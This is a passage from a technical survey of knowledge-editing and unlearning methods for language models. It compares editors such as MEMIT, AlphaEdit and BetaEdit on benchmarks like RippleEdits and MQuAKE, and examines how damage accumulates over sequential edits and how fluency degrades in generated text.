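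The two-input layer from the earlier example shows where the extra deviation comes from. With C = diag(100, 1) and the key (1, 1), the update is about R · (0.01, 0.99). With an identity matrix, it is R · (0.5, 0.5). If new wording raises the second input by 0.1, the output moves by 0.099R with the covariance and 0.05R without it. If it raises the first input by 0.1 instead, the output moves by 0.001R with the covariance and 0.05R without it. The covariance makes the edit more fragile only when rewording affects inputs that are rarely active in the retain set. For changes in random directions, the output typically moves in proportion to the length of the update, which is 0.99R with the covariance and 0.71R without it. The identity matrix gives the shortest update that makes the edit exactly.

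Removing the covariance was not enough for every model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deviation fell from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7. The full method, RoSE, therefore also computes the new output from eight phrasings of each fact, which increases the tolerance. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RoSE succeeded on 86.7% of instructed questions about the edited facts, compared with 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT for editing several facts about one subject.

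Dropping the covariance barely affected unrelated facts. The locality score, which measures whether those facts stay the same, was 63.3% with RoSE and 63.8% with MEMIT-Merge, compared with 64.3% before editing. Liu and colleagues argue that the model's geometry already protects these facts. Keys for different subjects are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen, so an update along one subject's key hardly affects another's. The argument fails for closely related subjects. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine of around 0.5, and an edit that made Elon Musk the releaser of the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. MEMIT-Merge, which uses the covariance, caused the same error.

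These results seem to conflict with those of Kwon and colleagues, who found that the choice of text for the covariance strongly affected how much maths and programming ability survived 2,000 edits. But the two studies tested different things. Liu and colleagues edited a few facts about one subject at a time, made at most 40 edits in sequence, and measured damage only to other facts, not to maths, code or general ability. The right angles they measured were between the keys of named subjects, and a maths problem may produce quite different keys.

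Small overlaps also add up over many edits. If each edit moves the output on an unrelated key by 0.04 times the edit's size, and the directions of these movements are unrelated, then 40 edits move it by about 0.04 · √40, or a quarter of the size of one edit. After 2,000 edits, the movement is about 1.8 times the size of one edit. An identity matrix may therefore be safe for editing a handful of facts but harmful for editing thousands.

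### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark RippleEdits to measure the logical ripple effect. It tests six kinds of consequence, which the table illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling | Changes |
| Compositionality I | Profession of Prince's sibling | Changes |
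| Compositionality II | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Changes |
| Subject aliasing | Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | Changes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | Stays |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Stays |

The last row shows how hard it is to separate facts that should change from facts that should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same, but they also describe a rule by which a person's mother follows from their sibling's mother. If the new sibling has a different mother, one of the facts has to change, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The benchmark depends on such rules, which Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand for 54 relations.

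The abstract describes RippleEdits as having 5,000 edits, but the data table lists 4,000. Half of the 4,000 are facts recently added to the public database Wikidata. The rest are false changes, 1,000 to random facts and 1,000 to facts about popular subjects. The edits have between 19 and 27 test questions each on average. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so the scores measure consistency rather than missing knowledge.

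They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a training gradient into a local edit. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and editor. Nearly every alias test succeeded, but tests of other consequences often failed. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and just under 38% on each kind of composition. Its score on relation specificity, which measures whether other facts about the subject are preserved, was similar to its composition scores, at 37.6%.

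Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On the random facts, this raised the average for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 48.7% with ROME to 82.5%, and GPT-3 reached 90.3%. LLaMA's score for facts that should stay the same rose from 38.9% to 69.6%. The model could often work out what followed from a new fact in its prompt, so it had the reasoning ability that the weight edits failed to engage.

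Resistance to change explains only some of the failures. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. But the sample included some questions whose answers should not have changed, and a wrong answer to those could not be the old one. The old answer must therefore account for a larger share of the failures among facts that should have changed.

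Recent editors still do poorly on the benchmark. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests five of them on GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of dependent facts that updated correctly and the percentage of facts that should have stayed the same but didn't.

| Editor | Dependent facts updated | Preserved facts broken |
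|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

*AlphaEdit* broke the most facts despite its null-space projection, which can't protect a fact about the edited subject that shares a key with the edit. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures. Huang and colleagues also found that editors broke more facts when the keys of the preserved facts were closer to the edited one. Closer keys helped dependent facts change, but only up to a point, beyond which facts with different new answers interfered with each other. These patterns are correlations across existing edits, since nobody deliberately varied the distances between keys.

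Huang and colleagues respond by giving the editor two lists, one of facts that must change, with their new answers, and one of facts that must stay. For the edited fact and each dependent one, the editor plans a new layer output vᵢ by minimising

Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − W·kᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes the new answers oᵢ likely. The second limits each change, more strictly when dᵢ is high, meaning that the key kᵢ points in nearly the same direction as the key of some fact that must stay. The third keeps the planned outputs of two facts close together when their keys are close, because one weight matrix can't easily send similar inputs to very different outputs. If the plan still fails to produce the new answers, the editor does not make the edit. The method improved the measures of propagation and preservation on RippleEdits by at least 7.0%. It can separate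 facts that should change from facts that must stay because a person or a set of rules has already sorted them.

### Questions that take several steps

A second benchmark, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a model can use an edited fact to answer questions that depend on it. Each question links two, three or four facts. For instance, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change. Some questions involve several edits. One asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

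Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions. It could state every individual fact a question needed in 91.3% of cases, so it failed mainly at combining them. After editing with ROME, it answered 7.4% of the questions, or 19.9% when Zhong and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. These scores are generous, because a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its three phrasings correctly. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models generally do worse as the number of steps grows.

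Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model instead of changing its weights, and so needs no retain set. MeLLo has the model split each question into smaller ones and checks every draft answer against the stored edits. It worked much better than the methods that edit weights.

Weight editors still do poorly on larger models. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested three of them on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B with 341 edits from *MQuAKE*, applied together. They kept only questions that both unedited models could answer under the old facts, and removed impossible edits, such as a country moving to another continent. Even with this easier selection, Qwen3 edited with *AlphaEdit* answered 17.6% of the multi-step questions correctly, and Llama answered 29.2%. The other two editors,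 ROME and MEMIT, scored lower on both models.

### Training on background stories

Gao and colleagues argue that a model learns to use a fact only if its training requires using it. In their method, another language model first writes a short news story that makes the new fact plausible. The model to be edited then writes about 30 questions per fact that need the fact as an intermediate step. A copy with the story in its prompt, the teacher, answers them. Finally, the edited model learns to match the teacher's output distribution, with the story withheld 90% of the time. The training loss is

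KL( p₀(r | story, q) ‖ p_θ(r | q) )

where q is a question and r the teacher's response.

This is the same divergence as in a retain-set penalty, but with the teacher as the reference. The teacher is given the story, so its answer about the capital of King's country can change while its answer about King's birthplace stays the same. In principle, this separates facts that depend on the edit from facts that don't, without anyone having to list them.

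The table shows Qwen3-32B's percentage accuracy on the *MQuAKE* edits when it answers without writing out its reasoning. Before editing, the model answered 96.5% of the questions about neighbouring facts correctly. The fourth row uses the same stories and training, but the questions ask for the new fact directly.

| Method | Edited facts | Neighbouring facts | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
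| ROME | 78.0 | 69.9 | 11.7 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 75.4 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 76.1 | 17.6 |
| Stories, direct questions | 99.8 | 61.2 | 36.0 |
| Stories, multi-step questions | 98.6 | 83.3 | 89.0 |

Training on multi-step questions scored more than twice as high as training on direct questions, and it also preserved neighbouring facts better. Updating the facts that should change therefore doesn't have to conflict with preserving their neighbours. Gao and colleagues also report that the model sometimes applied new knowledge where it did not belong, which is consistent with the remaining 13-point loss on neighbouring facts.

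General ability hardly changed. Qwen3's MMLU score was 86.8% before editing and between 86.1% and 86.8% after it, across three sets of edits and two forms of training. Llama's stayed within 0.1 points of its original 85.1%. As with unlearning, a stable MMLU score does not rule out damage close to the target. Gao and colleagues also did not separately test whether the models could still write programs or long mathematical solutions.

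When Qwen3 reasoned step by step, the version trained only on final answers fell from 89.0% to 43.6% on the multi-step questions. In one case, it recalled the edited fact that Japan's official language is Swedish, then added that the language is actually Japanese and gave that answer. Training on the teacher's full reasoning raised the score to 83.0%, with 87.1% on neighbouring facts. The weight editors also did worse with step-by-step reasoning, and *AlphaEdit*'s recall of the edited facts themselves fell from 97.6% to 35.5%.

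The stories were essential to this result. When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher a bare statement of each fact, it often generated reasoning that labelled the fact as fictional or inconsistent with its existing knowledge, and the edited model learned to do the same. When that model wrote out its reasoning, it recalled only 2.2% of the edited facts and answered 4.0% of the multi-step questions correctly. It scored 97.2% on neighbouring facts, about the same as the unedited model's 96.5%, because it had learned almost none of the edits. A high locality score alone therefore doesn't show that an edit was good.

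Putting facts in the prompt remains competitive with training. *RIPPLECOT*, which retrieves edited facts and adds worked examples to the prompt, scored 83.2% on the multi-step questions and 84.1% on neighbouring facts when the model wrote out its reasoning. It uses an average of 775 input tokens per question, compared with 32 for the trained model, but requires no training for each update. When Gao and colleagues supplied exactly the right facts in the prompt, without worked examples, the scores rose to 93.5% and 89.8%. The model still lost some neighbouring facts, so a teacher model given the right facts is also an imperfect reference.

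Gao and colleagues also tried a small retain set made only of facts that don't depend on the edit. For an edit to the British head of state, it might include "What river flows through London?" They collected the original model's answers to 60 such questions per edit and added an ordinary loss on those answers with a weight of 0.3. They tested this on 38 realistic updates, such as new heads of government and company CEOs, using the version trained on direct questions with full reasoning. Accuracy on neighbouring facts rose from 85.5% to 90.1%, compared with 97.0% before editing, and recall of the edited facts stayed at 100%. The retain set did little to spread the change to dependent facts, as the multi-step score rose only from 44.4% to 44.6%.

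## How damage builds up over many edits

The damage from one edit may be too small to notice, but keeping a model up to date can take thousands of edits. Sequential editing applies each edit to the model produced by the previous one. A retain-set penalty limits the damage each edit adds, but not the total.

In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that repeated editing makes a model forget gradually at first and then catastrophically, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) recount in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. The same year, Gu and colleagues reported that editing harms general abilities and proposed RECT, which sets the smallest entries of each update to zero. A model that has lost its general abilities can't absorb new facts either, so the two failures tend to appear together.

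### How small disturbances add up

Suppose that each edit moves a layer's output on some preserved key by 0.001 of that output's original length. If all the movements point the same way, 2,000 edits move the output by 2,000 · 0.001 = 2.0, or twice its original length. If their directions are random, the typical total is only √2,000 · 0.001, or about 0.045. In general, n movements of length ε whose directions have an average cosine of ρ add up to about

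ε · √( n + n(n − 1)ρ )

An average cosine of 0.01 raises the total disturbance from 0.045 to 0.20, and an average cosine of 0.1 raises it to 0.63. The penalty on each edit is the same in all these cases because it depends on the squared disturbance, which is 0.000001 every time, so testing any single edit reveals almost nothing wrong.

The standard formula also does not account for damage from earlier edits. MEMIT's update, Δ = R·K₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, is derived by assuming that W·K₀ = V₀, which is true of the original weights. After some edits, W·K₀ = V₀ + E, where E is the damage so far. Minimising the original objective would then add a second term to the update, −λEK₀ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, which would repair part of the damage. The standard formula leaves this term out, so each new edit uses the damaged model as its reference.

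### Why null-space projection leaks

Null-space projection would stop damage from building up if each edit's disturbance were exactly zero, but in practice it isn't. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so the preserved keys use every input direction at least slightly. Its true null space then contains only the zero vector, and an editor confined to it couldn't change anything. *AlphaEdit* therefore needs its cut-off of about 0.01 or 0.02.

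*BetaEdit* (Liu et al.) defines leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, the overall change in the layer's outputs on the preserved keys. An update of length 1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.02 has a leakage of √0.02, or about 0.14. The total leakage from 2,000 such updates is about 283 if they all point the same way and 6.3 if their directions are random.

Leakage was measured over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, using deliberately false facts from the CounterFact benchmark. With *AlphaEdit*, leakage grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has only a covariance penalty. This is probably because *AlphaEdit* only weakly penalizes changes along directions with eigenvalues just below its cut-off. At the usual settings, MEMIT's penalty weight for a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.02 is 15,000 · 0.02 = 300, while *AlphaEdit* uses a weight of 10 for every direction it allows.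 Among those directions, MEMIT's weight is higher wherever the eigenvalue is above about 0.0007.

Besides restoring the covariance penalty, *BetaEdit* recomputes the projection periodically, for instance after every 1,000 edits, to exclude directions that earlier edits used. After 5,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time with the full method, LLaMA3 recalled 89.0% of the new facts and scored 59.0 on MMLU. Removing either change reduced recall to zero and the MMLU score to 10.0. Editing also failed when the penalty's weight was 0 or 10, while a weight of 10,000 protected unrelated facts but made the edits less successful.

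### Three ways to apply the next edit

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, a group that includes the authors of *BetaEdit*, compare how fast the weights can grow under three update rules. For edit number t, let kₜ be the key and rₜ the required change in the layer's output. Leaving out the penalty weights, an editor that ignores past edits uses

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

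An editor can instead penalise changes to the outputs of past edits by adding their keys to the matrix:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀAₜ⁻¹, where Aₜ = K₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ

Their own batch-equivalent rule also takes account of what past edits have already done to the output on the new key:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + ( rₜ − (Wₜ₋₁ − W₀)kₜ )kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

Here rₜ is the change required relative to the original model, and the subtraction leaves only the part that is still missing. The result is exactly what the editor would get by making all t edits in one batch. The editor only has to store two running sums, one of kₜkₜᵀ and one of rₜkₜᵀ, rather than the individual edits.

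The bounds on weight growth assume that no key in the sequence is longer than a, that no required change is longer than b, and that the keys have an average square of at least α in every input direction. In the table, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ. The last column applies the rules to a single weight, where the one preserved key and every edit's key equal 1 and every edit requires the same change r.

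| Rule | Upper bound on growth in the weight norm | Single weight after 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore past edits | b·t / (2√μ) | 1,000r |
| Penalise changes to past edits | (1 + ln t)·ab/α | 7.2r |
| Batch-equivalent | ab/α | just under r |

In the single-weight example, each edit moves the weight by r/2 if the penalty ignores past edits. If the penalty also covers changes to past edits, the steps shrink as r/2, r/3, r/4 and so on, and their sum grows logarithmically with the number of edits. Making all t edits in one batch would move the weight by r·t/(t + 1), which never exceeds r.

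The example is a worst case because the required change stays at r even after earlier edits have made it. If the editor recalculated the required change from the current weight each time, the weight would settle near its target even under the rule that ignores past edits. Linear growth requires a long run of edits that move the weight in the same direction.

The bounds describe the shape of the growth better than its size. The value of α can't exceed the keys' average squared component in the direction where that average is smallest. If that average is below 0.02, the constant ab/α is more than 50 times ab. The assumptions can also fail near collapse, when they matter most, because the keys and required changes can grow along with the weights. Then a and b are no longer fixed, and the weights can grow explosively.

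In the experiments, the three rules ranked in the order that the bounds suggest. Methods that ignored past edits typically failed after a few hundred edits, while those that penalised changes to past edits lasted for thousands. When MEMIT included this penalty, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on SST, a test of sentiment recognition in film reviews, fell steeply. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT lasted for all 10,000 edits, although the weight norm in the first edited layer of Qwen3-8B still rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

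Trimming each update afterwards, as RECT does, reduces the growth but doesn't change its basic rate. Liu and colleagues applied RECT and three similar methods to a version of *AlphaEdit* that ignored past edits. The methods delayed its collapse, but it still lasted only a few hundred edits.

### Why past edits need protection

Penalising changes to past edits protects general abilities as well as the edits themselves. The *BetaEdit* paper proves that this penalty makes the total change in the weights smaller, as long as no two updates oppose each other. Earlier edits changed the layer most in the directions of their keys, so penalising changes in those directions makes new updates overlap less with old ones.

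Liu and colleagues tested whether a generally stronger penalty would work as well. They doubled MEMIT's λ to 30,000 and, in a separate test, replaced the keys of past edits with random ones. Both changes slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but also made editing less successful. As with a single intervention, a larger λ limits the intended change along with the damage. Using the actual past keys concentrates the penalty where updates would otherwise accumulate.

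This protection fails when many edits share a key. Keys usually come from the subject's name, which differs from fact to fact. In one test, the editor instead took them from the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with past edits in the penalty, the edited LLaMA3 model recalled only 54.7% of the new facts after 300 edits and none after 2,000. With keys taken from subject names, it recalled 96.8% after 300 edits and 95.6% after 2,000. The same problem could arise when a developer edits many facts about one person.

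### Rounding errors and edits in several layers

Even rounding errors can build up. Liu and colleagues ran the batch-equivalent rule in three ways that would give identical weights in exact arithmetic. Updating both the weights and the matrix inverse step by step gave a success rate of 81.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B. Recomputing the inverse at each step raised it to 88.2%. Recomputing the whole update from the original weights, using the two running sums, raised it to 91.3%, the same as editing in one batch.

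The equivalence with batch editing also requires the keys and required changes to stay fixed, which they do if the editor computes them from the original model and changes each layer independently. But in MEMIT's procedure, changing an early layer alters the inputs to later ones, so sums recorded for those layers go out of date. In a test of that procedure, sequential editing with targets computed from the original model succeeded on 89.7% of edits, compared with 92.1% for one batch. Computing each target from the current model raised the sequential rate to 93.8%.

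### Damage to the dominant directions of a weight matrix

The total growth of a weight matrix doesn't reveal which of its functions the edits have damaged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, study this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

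Each component takes the part of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and produces an output along uᵢ. The dominant components are those with the largest singular values.

A model's general ability depends heavily on a few of these components. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt weight matrices of LLaMA3-8B from only their largest components, which made up 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its performance on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks. They then added random disturbances of equal size to different groups of components. Performance dropped sharply when they disturbed the dominant groups, but changed little when they disturbed the smallest components.

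The model was then edited with MEMIT, using 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 rounds of 100. GLUE scores were stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. The dominant directions also rotated, and by round 20 they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. *AlphaEdit* caused the same rotation more slowly. After 10,000 edits, the highest similarity between a dominant direction and any original direction was below 0.3.

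The timing leaves some doubt about whether rotation of the dominant components caused the decline in general ability. An overall measure of similarity to the original dominant components dropped sharply only after about round 15, when general ability was already falling. The weights were also growing, so rotation and growth could both have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence with REVIVE, which filters each update before the editor applies it. REVIVE expresses the update in terms of the weight matrix's own directions and removes every part that involves a dominant input or output direction. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased a measure of the weights' size from 105.5 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163.5 with it. On LLaMA3, editors with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of the model's original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits, whereas performance with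 MEMIT alone collapsed after about 3,000.

REVIVE doesn't fully separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size, because deleting part of an update also makes it smaller. However, the test with equal-sized disturbances shows that direction matters even when size is fixed.

### How many edits AlphaEdit can withstand

Published tests disagree about how long *AlphaEdit* protects a model. Fang and colleagues found general ability largely unchanged after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced that result with the official code, then continued to 10,000 edits. On Llama3-8B, several GLUE scores began to decline steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits, which they describe as gradual degradation rather than collapse. In other tests on LLaMA3 models, *AlphaEdit* failed much sooner. But Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for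 Language Models* that *AlphaEdit* still worked well after 4,000 edits.

| Test | Model | Edits per round | Result for *AlphaEdit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | LLaMA3 | 100 | General ability stable to 3,000 edits |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama3-8B | 100 | Steady decline from about 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 100 | General ability collapsed after about 8,000 |
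| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 1 | 90.2% success on the edits after 4,000 |
| *BetaEdit* | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 1 | No new facts recalled after 5,000 |
| *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 1 | Failed after 2,000 |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse, but few users would call Llama3-8B merely degraded after 10,000 edits in the reproduction. By then, its score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits.

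The success measures also differ. Suresh and Hariharan count a CounterFact edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a broken model that chooses between them at random scores about 50%. The papers on *BetaEdit* and the batch-equivalent rule require the new answer to be the most probable of all, so a broken model scores about 0%. The same failure may explain both results after 5,000 edits, when Llama3-8B scored 49.0% in Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction and the model in the *BetaEdit* tests scored 0%.

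The reproduction's figures for 5,000 edits are hard to trust, however. All four models in that test scored between 48.2% and 49.2%. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B had recovered to 69.4% and GPT-J to 97.8%, although further editing shouldn't repair a broken model. In the *BetaEdit* tests, GPT-J still recalled 95.9% of the new facts after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an error in the evaluation.

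The number of edits per round probably explains some of the remaining differences. The editor computes the edits in a round together, so fewer separate updates accumulate. In the single-weight example, 2,000 edits in rounds of 100 add up to about 20r when the editor ignores past edits, compared with 1,000r when it makes them one at a time. When it penalises changes to past edits, the totals are 3.6r in rounds of 100 and 7.2r one at a time. This fits the late collapse that Zhang and colleagues found, but not the high success rate that Xu and colleagues found with one edit per round. Guessing can't explain that rate, because ROME and MEMIT scored zero on the same measure.

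The published form of *AlphaEdit* already includes a term that protects past edits, so that protection doesn't explain the conflict either. A more likely factor is how the editor spreads an edit over several layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* changed each layer independently in its tests instead of following *AlphaEdit*'s procedure. The models may also have differed, since some papers specify the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3 and others don't. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

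Results vary by model. With one edit per round, *AlphaEdit* recalled 82.6% of the new facts in GPT-J after 10,000 edits but none in LLaMA3 or Qwen3 after 5,000. On Phi3 and Gemma2, it did no better than guessing after only 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan tentatively attribute this to differences in how those models are built.

The test data matter as well. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA3 from ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, *AlphaEdit* still had an 84.2% success rate. Before editing, the model already gave the desired answer to more than a third of the ZsRE questions, but to fewer than 1% of the CounterFact prompts. ZsRE edits therefore require smaller changes on average, which probably slows the build-up of damage.

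*AlphaEdit* damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects even within its stable range. In the reproduction, Llama3-8B's score on facts about these subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0% after 2,000 edits.

### How far newer methods hold

Several newer methods last longer, though their developers tested them under different conditions. The table gives results for CounterFact edits.

| Method | Model | Edits | Edits per round | Edit success |
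|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BetaEdit* | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 1 | 73.2% |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 1 | 91.3% |
| MOSE | LLaMA3-8B | 4,000 | 1 | 98.9% |
| *AlphaEdit* with REVIVE | LLaMA3-8B | 20,000 | 100 | 97.5% |

The figure for REVIVE is based only on whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so it isn't comparable with those for *BetaEdit* and MEMIT.

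General ability declined only slightly with *BetaEdit* and batch-equivalent MEMIT. With *BetaEdit*, LLaMA3's MMLU score fell from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. With batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. The edits were less robust. After 10,000 edits, the Qwen model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded prompts.

Xu and colleagues propose MOSE, a method that multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so the norm of the weights stays the same. Xu and colleagues report that MOSE retained 95.7% of general abilities across four types of task, including summarisation and question answering.

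A constant norm can't explain this success by itself. A random rotation would also preserve the norm, but it would scramble the layer's outputs. MOSE avoids this by choosing the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

λ‖QW₀K₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖QW₀K₁ − V₁‖²

The first term is the usual retain-set penalty. MOSE also complicates the spectral explanation, because multiplying by Q rotates all the output directions, including the dominant ones. Some rotation must therefore be harmless, at least when a penalty limits its effect on preserved outputs.

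REVIVE has been tested on the longest sequence of edits, but Zhang and colleagues report GLUE scores only up to 10,000 edits. Its protection doesn't extend to facts about similar subjects. LLaMA3's score on these facts fell from 89.7% to 57.7% after 20,000 edits with *AlphaEdit* and REVIVE, and guessing would score about 50%. Protecting more of the dominant components helps preserve these facts but makes edits less successful on reworded prompts. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 10% to 30% in a test with 10,000 MEMIT edits, the score on similar facts rose from 62.2% to 71.9%, while success on reworded prompts fell from 84.6% to 67.6%.

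Developers can also avoid the build-up by leaving the weights unchanged. GRACE stores edits separately and replaces an activation whenever the input matches a stored key. After 10,000 edits, LLaMA3 with GRACE recalled every new fact and scored slightly higher on unrelated facts than with a batch-equivalent version of *AlphaEdit* (21.6% against 20.8%). But it gave the new answer to only 13.8% of reworded prompts, compared with 71.4% with batch-equivalent *AlphaEdit*.

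Most tests of long editing sequences measured general ability with classification or multiple-choice questions, which may miss damage to longer reasoning. Kwon and colleagues found severe damage of this kind on GSM8K when they edited Qwen3-8B sequentially. None of the long-sequence tests of *BetaEdit*, batch-equivalent editing, MOSE or REVIVE included maths problems that require a written solution.

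## Loss of fluency in generated text

A retain-set penalty usually doesn't measure how errors build up when a model writes a long answer. The penalty compares the changed model with the original on existing text, so every prediction follows a correct context, even if the model would have got the previous token wrong. In use, the model continues its own output, so a bad token becomes part of the context for later ones, and the answer may never recover.

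### Why a next-token penalty can miss the damage

Suppose the changed model has a 0.5% chance of making an error at each token, and otherwise writes what the original would have written. A 200-token answer then has a 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no errors. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance is below 1%. If the original model would never make these errors, KL(original ‖ changed) on existing text is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats per token. As shown earlier, a change that few users would notice can produce a KL divergence just as large.

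Existing text also doesn't show what the model does after an error. Suppose a model that has gone off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. In a very long text, it spends about 5% of its tokens off course. If it goes off course equally often but the chance of recovery is only 0.1%, it spends about 83% of them off course. Both models have the same penalty on retain texts without such errors. The penalty can differ between them only if it is computed on text that the changed model has written, as the one in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* is.

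Some definitions of fluency don't test the text a model generates. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) counts fluency as preserved if the average loss on function words, which carry grammar and structure, rises by no more than a set amount. This loss is measured with the correct preceding words supplied to the model, so a model could meet the standard and still break down when writing its own answer.

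Steering can also reduce fluency because the vector usually acts on every token. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect can accumulate until the activations drift away from those of natural text and the output becomes repetitive. The paper's remedies include rescaling each steered activation to its original length and limiting its component along the steering vector. Another is to make the model less likely to choose tokens it has already written, which suppresses the repetition but doesn't correct the activations.

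### What broken text looks like

The most obvious failure is repetition. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that, after gradient ascent, answers "always always always" to questions about the forgotten authors, the authors it should remember and general facts. Its scores on the forgotten material drop to their minimum, so the collapse looks like perfect forgetting.

Other failures depend on the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. After gradient ascent, the model answered with little but stray punctuation. After RMU, it answered correctly unless a harmless preface about biosecurity came before the question. With a similar preface, the RMU model answered a question about which blood cells carry oxygen with an almost fluent but unrelated description of a group of people involved in accidents in 2019.

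An answer may also fail to end. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength, while two other methods produced answers no longer than the unsteered model's.

### What the measures miss

Perplexity on existing text has the same weakness as the penalty. A common alternative is to have the changed model write an answer and measure that answer's perplexity under the original model. This covers the text users see, but repetitive text can score well because repetition is easy to predict once it has started. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, give an example from *TOFU*. The original model's log-likelihood, evidently averaged over tokens, is −1.50 for an answer that only repeats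 "keen" and −1.00 for a coherent answer from a retrained model. These correspond to perplexities of 4.5 and 2.7, a small difference given that the first answer is nonsense. Fluent text on the wrong subject can also have a low perplexity.

Knowledge editors usually measure fluency by n-gram entropy, which *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) describes as a test for excessive repetition. With the weights in *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) and a misprinted sign corrected, the score is

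F = (2/3)·H₂ + (4/3)·H₃, where Hₙ = −Σ gₙ(k) · log₂ gₙ(k)

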